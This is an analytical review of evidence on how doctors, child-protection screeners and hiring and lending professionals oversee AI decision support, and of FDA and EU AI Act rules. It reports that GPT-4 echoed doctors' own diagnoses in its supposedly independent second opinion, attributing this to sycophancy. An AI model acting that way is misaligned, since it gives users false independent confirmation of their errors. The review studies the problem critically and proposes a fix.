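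Evidence from hospitals comes mainly from sepsis alerts, which warn that a patient may have sepsis but don't specify a treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2026 and wrote that early detection systems have improved patient outcomes only modestly, largely because they do not consistently change what clinicians do. Users often report that such systems flag irrelevant cases or patients whose condition the team already knows about. A clinician who ignores an alert is therefore not always rejecting correct advice, because they may already have started treatment.

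Good results on past data do not guarantee that a system will help patients. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but made patients' outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

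## Diagnostic assistants that compare the doctor's reasoning with their own

Most decision-support systems give the same advice whatever the doctor thinks about the case, so the doctor has to work out where the two judgements differ. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had GPT-4 make the comparison. Without retraining the model, they instructed it to assess the case, compare its assessment with the doctor's and criticise both.

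The doctors worked on written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave the same kinds of answer as the physicians in Qazi's trials, from a list of three possible diagnoses to next steps. When the AI gave a second opinion, the process went like this:

1. The doctor assesses the case without AI, using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google.
2. The doctor pastes the case and their own answers into the chat.
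3. GPT-4 gives its assessment, with five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps.
4. GPT-4 writes a synthesis of the two assessments. This is a table that shows whether each diagnosis came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it.
5. The doctor can question any part of the output in conversation.
6. The doctor keeps or revises their answers.

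When the AI gave a first opinion, the doctor pasted in only the case and saw GPT-4's assessment before writing anything. The synthesis was then optional.

### What the doctors scored

Seventy American physicians took part in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to the first-opinion version and 43 to the second-opinion version, and each physician completed as many of the six cases as they could in an hour. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it on a 19-point scale.

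| | Average score | Gain over doctors without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The AI alone scored 90%, according to the paper's abstract, and this figure seems to be the median. Its score did not differ significantly from the scores of the doctors who used it. As in the dermatology trial, the order made no measurable difference to the overall result.

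These percentages are shares of a 19-point score, not rates of correct diagnosis. Only 4 of the points are for the final diagnosis and next steps. The rest are for plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them, and a doctor could have earned some of those by copying GPT-4's lists. But the doctors also improved on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most. In the second-opinion group, the score on this part rose by 14.9 percentage points after doctors saw the AI's output, going up in 52 cases and down in 12. The first-opinion group scored another 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16).

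The 75% score comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers. Their later gain therefore includes any corrections they would have made on a second look without AI, which no group was given.

It is also unclear whether doctors benefited from the comparison or only from seeing the AI's answer. Doctors in the first-opinion group did at least as well, although they didn't have to look at the synthesis. In the second-opinion group, 14 of the 43 doctors typed nothing beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed an answer. Isolating the value of the synthesis would have required another group that saw GPT-4's assessment without it.

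Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement they found, because doctors in an earlier trial with the same cases gained no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But 32% of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs, so experience could explain part of the difference in results.

### A second opinion that echoed the first

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. But in the second-opinion version, its prompt already contained those answers, and the person running the sessions noticed that GPT-4's supposedly independent assessments often resembled them.

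To check whether the doctor's answers influenced GPT-4's, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and counted how often GPT-4's list included all three diagnoses that a second-opinion doctor had first written down. It did so in 14 of 29 cases when it had received the doctor's answers, and in 1 of 29 when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 15 and 7. The team decided on this analysis after seeing the transcripts, and it covers only two of the six vignettes, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 to 1.

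The likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

This weakens the second opinion in two ways. If three of the AI's five diagnoses repeat the doctor's, only two places remain for something the doctor overlooked. The synthesis would also attribute a repeated diagnosis to both doctor and AI, and a doctor who had made a mistake might take this as independent support. In the opening example, the doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI in 85. If the AI copied the doctor's answer half the time, the best attainable score would fall from 97 to about 88.

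GPT-4 did not copy the doctors' answers outright, so the real loss was probably smaller, and the second-opinion group still improved. The problem also looks simple to fix, since software could send the model the case alone, save its assessment, and add the doctor's answers only for the synthesis. Telling the model to ignore text it has already received is a much weaker safeguard.

The same tendency could affect the conversation afterwards. One doctor pointed out that GPT-4 had described a patient's temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as a fever, although it was below the usual threshold. GPT-4 corrected its answer. The doctor was right, but the trial did not test whether GPT-4 would have changed its answer as readily for a doctor who was wrong.

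### Giving the user grounds to object

Other researchers have tried to show users where they might challenge a system's advice. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents competing interpretations from several AI agents, each with its own task. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* splits advice by data source. The copilot in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lets clinicians trace a risk prediction back through the patient's records. Not all of these studies checked whether users made better decisions.

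| Study | Users | Accuracy of users' decisions | Users' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | Measured, and higher than without AI | Almost all liked the system |
| Koh and colleagues | 22 psychiatry clinicians | Not measured | Better grounds for challenge than with a simpler system |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 240 used-car buyers | Measured, with no significant gain from splitting the advice | Collected, but not the main test |
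| Zhu and colleagues | 16 clinicians | Measured, and similar with and without AI | Less mental effort, more confidence |

**CHORAL** is for psychiatrists who see a patient every few weeks and have data on the patient's sleep, movement and phone use between visits. The data are ambiguous because a patient who has become less active may be depressed, anxious or sleeping badly, or may be less active for a reason unrelated to illness.

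The system first works out how the patient's behaviour has changed from their own baseline. It then assesses depression, anxiety, stress and sleep separately, each without access to the other assessments, so that an early conclusion about depression can't influence the others. It lists missing information, separating facts that the records could supply from those the doctor must ask about. Finally, it combines the assessments and keeps the disagreements and revisions visible.

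CHORAL's predictions are not very accurate, so there is plenty to challenge. Its balanced accuracy (average accuracy across the outcome categories) was 67.3%, compared with 67.2% for assuming that every patient would stay the same. That assumption misses every deterioration, whereas CHORAL caught 40% of the cases in which a patient went from low to high symptoms. Since its balanced accuracy was still almost the same, CHORAL must have lost about as much accuracy elsewhere, presumably by predicting changes that did not happen.

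The 22 clinicians rated CHORAL significantly higher than a single-agent version for showing alternative interpretations, giving them grounds to challenge its judgements, and helping them decide what to rely on and what to verify. It had no clear advantage in setting priorities for follow-up or fitting into their work. These ratings are opinions, and they don't show whether clinicians would object to wrong predictions more often than to right ones. Clinicians may also lack the time to use the system. One psychiatrist whom Koh and colleagues interviewed while designing it said there was no time to read lengthy text in an appointment.

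### When two sources agree

A radiologist might want to know whether an AI's diagnosis came from the scan, the blood tests or both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a display of this kind of information in a used-car task, with participants who had no medical training. They judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers ran the model three times for each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications and once with both. Half the participants saw only the verdict based on both, and the others saw all three verdicts.

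The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right for 75% of them, both when the photographs and specifications agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement between them therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right.

| | Combined verdict only | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agreed: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
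| Sources disagreed: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources disagreed: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement as proof and did not act on disagreement. Across all the cars, corrective overrides (rejections of wrong advice) fell from 41.9% to 35.8% when participants saw the separate verdicts. They also followed correct advice 4.9 percentage points more often. Overall accuracy rose by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. At these rates, the display would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 55% of the time.

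In a real system, disagreement between sources might well predict errors, and users who learned how often such cases turned out badly might come to treat it as a warning. These participants never found out whether they were right. Still, the result is a problem for any display that relies on the user to interpret a conflict, including CHORAL's. It also shows why GPT-4's repetition of the doctor's diagnosis matters, since people seem ready to count a second opinion as evidence without asking whether it is independent. The photograph and specification verdicts both came from GPT-5.1, so they could also share the same mistakes.

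### Questioning a risk score

AICare, which Zhu and colleagues tested, predicts whether a patient with kidney failure will die within a year, or whether a woman expecting more than one baby will give birth early. It plots the risk over successive visits and lists the measurements that contributed most to it. Clicking on a measurement, such as albumin, plots its history over the risk curve. A language model summarises the findings, and another screen compares the patient with others.

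Sixteen clinicians, including two nurses and some students, assessed ten real cases in their own specialty, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model had got wrong. With AICare, clinicians reported significantly less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy was about the same.

Senior clinicians examined the underlying data most actively, using the records to test the model's logic, which Zhu and colleagues call "adversarial verification". Junior clinicians clicked less and used the display mainly to organise their own analysis. The senior clinicians' checking is what one would hope for from experts, but it is not yet evidence of better decisions. With only 80 AI-assisted assessments, the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy. If clinicians become more confident without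 becoming more accurate, they may be less likely to ask a colleague about a doubtful case.

The study compared AICare with no AI, so it could not test whether the tools for questioning the model helped clinicians catch its errors. That would have required a third condition in which clinicians saw the risk score without those tools.

### The case against intervening

All these designs assume that the doctor should have the last word. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla disputed this in an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to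 make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some clinical tasks without a doctor by 2030.

The essay's main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people alone did better than the AI, but where the AI did better, people with the final say did significantly worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of doctors and AI did not beat the AI alone. The essay attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. It also predicts that the gap will widen, because doctors who rely on AI may lose skill.

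Overriding an accurate AI can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor overrides it in 10. Even if the doctor caught all five of its errors, the other five overrides would be wrong, and the total would still be 95 right. Emanuel similarly argues in Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI. Several results described earlier fit this. In the eardrum study, clinicians with AI were right 90% of the time and the AI alone 95%. In the used-car experiment, even the group that saw all three verdicts with explanations was right only 66.9% of the time, against 75% for the AI.

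The trial by Everett and colleagues fits this pattern less well. Its doctors scored slightly below the AI alone, but the difference was not significant, and they did clearly better with the AI than without it. Giving doctors more ways to question the AI doesn't necessarily lead to more overrides. In that trial, most changes brought doctors closer to good answers, and in the used-car experiment, the extra information made people override less.

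Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of what a doctor's review is worth, because it counts a harmless error and a fatal one equally. A doctor who needlessly changes several good recommendations but stops one lethal dose may lower average accuracy and still do more good than harm. Most of the evidence also comes from simulated or written cases, as the essay acknowledges. Everett's vignettes, for example, supplied the history, examination and test results. In a clinic somebody has to obtain these, and a doctor may notice something that never reaches the AI. This is a reason to ask for a doctor's judgement when the doctor has information the AI lacks, but it gives little reason to have the doctor reread the same text and decide again.

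### The American Medical Association's reply

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, had already taken the opposite position at its annual meeting in June 2026, where it adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. Two days after the essay appeared in JAMA, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported on a new AMA framework that keeps doctors responsible for clinical judgement. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

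Whyte also criticised the evidence, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, objecting that many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments and that some did not support the essay's conclusion. He pointed to a February 2026 study in Nature in which most patients could not communicate well enough with language models to benefit from the information the models could provide. Emanuel answered that the essay is a prediction of what AI will do in four years.

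The objection about simulations is fair, but it applies equally to most of the trials in which AI helped doctors. The Nature study is a good argument against leaving patients alone with a chatbot, but it offers little evidence about the essay's more specific claim, which concerned whether a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis improves it. Whyte's remark about chest pain concerns what patients want, and they may reasonably want a human doctor even if the diagnosis is somewhat less accurate. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, makes a more careful version of this argument. He heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and agrees with the essay that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases. He thinks the essay gives too little weight to what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

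Both sides have something at stake. The AMA represents doctors, whose role is in question. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that uses AI to treat patients online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

### Older models

Some of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have outperformed. Everett and colleagues used GPT-4, and according to Medical Economics, most studies of medical AI since 2024 did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that one early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of 76 real emergency cases. The two experienced doctors tested against it did so in 55% and 50%.

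Doctors have less reason to override a more accurate model, but greater accuracy would not necessarily stop the echoing that Everett and colleagues found, since a model can be good at diagnosis and still shift its answers toward the doctor's. The age of the language model matters less for AICare, because its risk predictions came from a separate model trained on hospital records.

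## Child protection, lending and hiring: faulty scores outside medicine

Two studies seem to have found opposite responses to faulty decision-support systems. Screeners at a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania often made up for risk scores that a software fault had set too low. In an experiment, hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany did not correct an AI that favoured men and Germans, although the researchers had told them it discriminated.

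### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Staff at the hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate some of them, such as allegations of physical or sexual abuse. A call screener decides whether to investigate or dismiss the rest, which include reports of neglect, truancy and parental drug use, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

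Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a risk score, which the tool computes from hundreds of items in government records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the original version worked:

1. For each child in the report, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would later place the child outside the home. Another estimated the chance of a further report about the child.
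2. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20.
3. The screener saw a single number, the highest of all these scores.
4. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the software marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

Suppose the highest score for a further report was 19 and the highest placement score was 12. The screener would see 19 but could dismiss the report without a supervisor's agreement. If the highest placement score were 18, the screener would need a supervisor's agreement to dismiss the report.

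The score is a forecast based on the family's records, and a high score does not mean that the allegation is true. The screener also knows what the caller said and can read the records. A screener can therefore reasonably dismiss a report with a high score even if the score is correct, for instance because the county has just investigated the same family.

### A fault that put zeros in place of records

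Between August 2016 and December 2017, some referrals received the wrong score, mainly because live database queries returned zeros where the records contained other values. A family with several earlier referrals could be scored as if it had none. Some scores also changed because staff later updated a case, for example by naming a different person as the suspected abuser. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it.

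De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores and compared screeners' decisions on correct and incorrect scores. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30% of the others. Their extra suspicion seems to have been justified, because after investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

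The evidence that screeners could resist scores that were too high is weaker. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated overestimated and correct scores about the same.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against faulty scores if they are free to contradict them. They suggest that screeners benefited from still having access to the correct records and from having learned to read them before the tool existed. The tool showed the score without an explanation or the underlying data. Displaying the data might have exposed the zeros, or it might have discouraged screeners from opening the original records. Every screener worked with the same display, so the study cannot show what effect this would have had.

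### Did screeners notice that the scores were wrong?

A screener who never looked at the score could have produced much of this pattern. If two families both have a displayed score of 13 but one should have had 18, that family has more in its records, and perhaps a more worrying call. A screener relying only on the records and the call would therefore investigate it more often. The results rule out screeners blindly following the score, but they don't show that anyone recognised a particular score as wrong.

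Screeners took some account of the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of referrals whose correct score called for the mandatory mark, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They investigated these referrals about as often even when the fault had hidden the mark. This may be because most of the displayed scores were still fairly high. The tool may also have led screeners to pay more attention to the records.

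The same team re-analysed the fault in a paper with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They found that it did not affect families at random, which makes sense because a false zero changes nothing for a family whose true count is zero. Among referrals with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low, and the odds that the investigation would lead to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. Apparently, these families were at greater risk than even the correct score indicated, and screeners had picked up some of that risk from other information.

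The re-analysis found hints of automation bias when mandatory marks were displayed by mistake. Screeners investigated these referrals more often than similar ones without the mark, and those investigations led to services or a reopened case less often. The evidence is weak because there were only 41 such referrals. With so few, the earlier figure of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and its difference from 66% could easily be due to chance.

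The data also do not show how often screeners were right. Nobody investigated the families they screened out, so any child they wrongly left without help is missing from the results. Screeners also did not record a judgement before seeing the score, which makes it impossible to calculate Schemmer's ratios.

### What has happened since

The county fixed the database queries and, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019), introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018. It still uses the tool. The score now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

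A Stanford team commissioned by the county compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. Screeners had become more likely to investigate high-risk children and less likely to investigate low-risk ones. The gap in investigations between Black and white children was 32% smaller, though this could be due to chance. The later period included the Covid-19 pandemic and changes in county policy, so the tool may not explain all the differences. The evaluation did not examine how staff handled wrong scores.

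The tool is controversial partly because of racial gaps. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of nine percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and other children, both before and after the tool was introduced. The gap would have been 15 points if the county had investigated only the highest-scoring cases. Screeners therefore kept the gap smaller than the tool alone would have made it, but this doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

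The best evidence on how staff discuss such scores comes from Douglas County, Colorado, which introduced a similar tool. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which had scores available. They found only two cases in which staff changed a decision because of a high score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to discount any that contradicted their own assessment. Staff argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for context.

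If screeners in Allegheny County did the same, they would have rejected many faulty scores without noticing the faults, along with some correct scores. A randomised trial that deliberately showed wrong scores could distinguish between these explanations, but De-Arteaga and colleagues consider that unethical with real children. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial that randomised only whether staff saw a score for a family.

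### An AI that users knew to be discriminatory

The EU's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether overseers provide that protection. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, could deliberately introduce a bias because its experiment put nobody's job or loan at risk.

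In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. As a stand-in for a job, they added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes. They also decided how much they would repay if they were lent 100 points that grew to 300. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would perform or repay well. The discriminatory models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the fair models used neither gender nor nationality.

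That summer, 706 human resources professionals and 705 bankers each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality. The researchers assigned 460 participants to work without AI, 474 to the fair AI and 477 to the discriminatory one. Everyone saw each applicant's gender, age group, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with AI also saw an overall grade and a grade for each trait, so the discriminatory AI might put a plus beside "Male" and a minus beside "Female". Unlike the doctors who saw Jabbour's biased X-ray models, these professionals knew about the bias from the start.

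They earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: average repayment from chosen applicants | 109.1 points | 107.2 points | 109.8 points |
| Bankers: if they had always followed the AI | | 114.9 points | 119.8 points |
| Human resources: average sums by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Human resources: if they had always followed the AI | | 61.2 | 64.8 |

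The professionals chose no better than chance, and neither AI helped them. Following the discriminatory AI would have earned them the most, even though its advice was unfair. The table probably overstates this advantage, because the models were trained on the same applicants they later rated. Even so, always following the discriminatory AI would have earned a banker only about 43 cents more, and a human resources professional about 84 cents more.

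### Did the overseers correct it?

Professionals chose the applicant whom the AI most strongly recommended only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but this is weak evidence of indifference to discrimination, because they paid so little attention to either AI that there was little room for a difference. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an earlier account of the experiment that overseers had "largely ignored" the advice.

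The AI had little influence, but enough to shift the average result. Italian applicants did worse when professionals used the discriminatory AI, even if the professionals were Italian. Italian professionals had shown no bias against Italian applicants when working alone. Male professionals favoured women when they worked without AI, favoured men when they used the discriminatory AI, and favoured neither when they used the fair one. Across the whole sample, the discriminatory AI reduced the gender gap, but only because its bias towards men offset the professionals' bias towards women.

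German professionals still favoured German applicants when they used the fair AI, so it did not remove bias either. Before making any choices, all the professionals had stated which types of applicant they preferred. Those who stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with either AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory that a fair AI might increase discrimination by helping biased people weigh everything else more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

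In interviews, 13 of the professionals gave other reasons for their decisions. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, and doubted that it could assess an interview. Several said they would put their employer's policy ahead of their own doubts. One remarked that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". These accounts are weak evidence of what drove the choices, because people in the experiment who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

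### Errors that only appear across many cases

A screener who reads a family's file can find an earlier referral that the score seems to have missed. Discrimination is much harder to see in a single decision, because there is usually some other reason to prefer the chosen applicant. Suppose a manager chooses between equally qualified men and women, one pair at a time, and picks the man 60% of the time. Over 12 pairs, the manager would pick about seven men. An unbiased manager would pick seven or more in 39% of such sets, so 12 pairs are too few to reveal the bias. Over 1,200 pairs, the biased manager would pick about 720 men instead of the expected 600, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

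A single case also cannot show that a child protection risk score is wrong. In Douglas County, children with the highest score had a 35% chance of removal within two years, so most of them would stay at home even if the score was perfectly accurate. To find out whether the score is wrong, the county would have to follow many children with the same score.

Correcting individual cases may also leave the cause of the errors unfixed. Screeners in Allegheny County seem to have compensated for the false zeros in many cases without discovering the fault. Detecting it reliably required comparing the tool's input data with the correct records across thousands of referrals.

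Three differences could explain why the hotline staff did better:

| | Allegheny County | Joint Research Centre | What the data test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users knew that the AI did not | The call, and the correct records | No further facts about the applicant | Neither study varied this |
| What one case could reveal | A conflict between the score and the file | That the AI graded gender and nationality, but not whether the final choice was biased | Neither study varied this |
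| Users' incentives and biases | Needed approval to dismiss marked cases; personal views not measured | Paid by results; preferences recorded in advance | Only the second study linked preferences to choices, and neither varied the incentives |

The most plausible explanation is that screeners had extra information they could use in place of a bad score, while the professionals had only the traits that the AI had already used. This is an interpretation, since the studies also differed in task, stakes and what counted as an error. The experiment does show that the discriminatory AI changed choices, because the researchers assigned it at random. The professionals' preferences were only correlated with their choices, but the choices could not have shaped the preferences, which were recorded first.

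Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor final decisions for bias, including overrides of the AI, instead of testing only the AI. Their experiment did not try such monitoring, but it shows why testing the AI alone is insufficient, because German professionals still favoured Germans even when the AI was fair.

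## What providers must tell users: the American and European rules

American and European law both rely on professionals to catch the mistakes of decision-support software, and both specify what providers should tell them to make this possible. In the United States, supplying this information can keep a product from counting as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016 for software that lets health care professionals check its recommendations for themselves. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency applies the exemption.

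### The four criteria

The guidance is not binding, but the criteria come from the statute. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
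3. It supports a professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

How often a measurement is taken partly determines whether the data count as medical information or a pattern. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device.

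To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that providers supply:

- the software's purpose, and the professionals and patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they must be
- a plain account of how it works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in which its performance is untested or varies widely
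- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything the software doesn't know, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

Providers may take another approach if it also makes independent review possible. The guidance warns against overloading users and suggests putting the facts that matter most to the decision first. Under the guidance, some developers may need to test usability, but they do not have to show that users catch wrong recommendations.

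Most of the recommended information describes the system and is the same for every patient, but it can still affect how much a doctor should trust a result. Suppose a program detects 85% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. If the provider tested it on a group in which half the patients were ill, about 89% of its positive results were right. In a clinic where only 5% of patients are ill, about 31% of its positive results will be right. A provider that disclosed the 89% without describing the test group would mislead the clinic.

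Information about the individual patient can reveal a mistake in that case. If the software reports that it had no recent kidney test, the doctor knows what to look up. But a warning about missing data would not have caught the fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool, because the software treated the false zeros as real values.

### A mammography example

One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, where the decision is not urgent. The provider states what the program is for, what it outputs and who it is for, and explains that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites.

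| Criterion | What the software does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Reads the radiologist's findings, not the mammogram | Yes |
| Medical information | Uses the patient's record | Yes |
| Supports a decision | Lists options for the doctor to consider | Yes |
| Independent review | Gives too little information about its inputs, data and reasons | No |

The program is therefore a device. The FDA objects that the provider does not adequately disclose which information the program takes from the record or the radiologist's report. The provider also does not explain whether it kept the development and validation data separate, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. The doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendations. If the program suggested an extra ultrasound, the doctor would not know whether the reason was dense breasts,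 a family history of cancer or an outdated entry in the record.

A program for kidney failure passes the same test. It lists treatment options from named clinical guidelines, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any expected information that is missing. A doctor can open the guideline and check the match, which is close to what Fok and Weld mean by verification.

The mammography program could presumably pass too if its provider supplied the missing information, including a list of the most influential variables. That would be a weaker safeguard, because such explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice in many of the experiments described earlier. Yet software that meets all four criteria can go on sale without FDA review, even if doctors can't check it in practice.

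### Urgent decisions and the change from 2022

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, however clear the alarm's explanations are. In its guidance, the agency argues that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. This is plausible, but the sepsis experiments described earlier can't confirm it, because the doctors in the mock ward had no deadline.

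The previous guidance, from September 2022, treated urgency as a reason software failed the requirement to support a decision without directing it. The FDA now considers urgency under the requirement for independent review instead, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

The 2026 guidance also relaxes how the FDA regulates software that gives a single recommendation. Such software normally fails the requirement to support a decision, because it gives a specific answer instead of a set of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

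Moving urgency to the independent-review criterion limits this leniency. The leniency can cover a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because that program also fails independent review. If urgency had remained only a matter of supporting the decision, the FDA might have had to overlook it along with the single answer.

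The leniency matters for diagnostic assistants built on language models. One FDA example is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and that may name just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. A product like the GPT-4 assistant that Everett and colleagues tested could fall into this group if a company sold it for that purpose. The company would still have to let doctors review the basis for the diagnoses, either by describing the product's data and validation or in some other way.

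### Software that reads images

Software that analyses a medical image is a device, whatever explanation it gives. EchoGo Pro, the breast screening programs, the chest X-ray models and the eardrum classifier are therefore all devices. So are programs that diagnose skin disease from photographs, because the FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. The independent-review criterion and its accompanying list of information therefore do not apply to most of the systems in the imaging trials.

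Instead, these products must follow the rules for device labelling. For devices that companies clear by showing they are equivalent to an existing product, as for those exempt from review before sale, the FDA describes the required labelling as adequate directions for use plus other information that the law prescribes. Federal rules add more for particular types of device. For radiology software that both marks suspicious areas and assesses them, the labelling must cover:

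- the patients it is for, and the users and their training
- how users should read scans with it
- its inputs and outputs, and the scanners it works with
- situations in which it may fail or perform below its usual level, such as poor image quality
- a detailed summary of its performance tests, including the cases used

This is much the same background information as the FDA recommends for exempt software. But labelling describes the product as a whole, and adequate directions for use need not include reasons for each result. EchoGo Pro could therefore reach the market with a rating of high or low risk, without reasons, and warnings about what not to use it for. The FDA's safeguard for such devices is its review of their performance.

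### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for all high-risk systems, whether or not users can check the advice. High-risk systems include software for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Three articles of the Act divide responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which is the hospital, bank or other organisation that uses it.

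Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear, complete and correct instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions also describe the system's performance for particular groups of people, list the inputs it needs, and give information that helps users interpret or explain its output.

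**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or override the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

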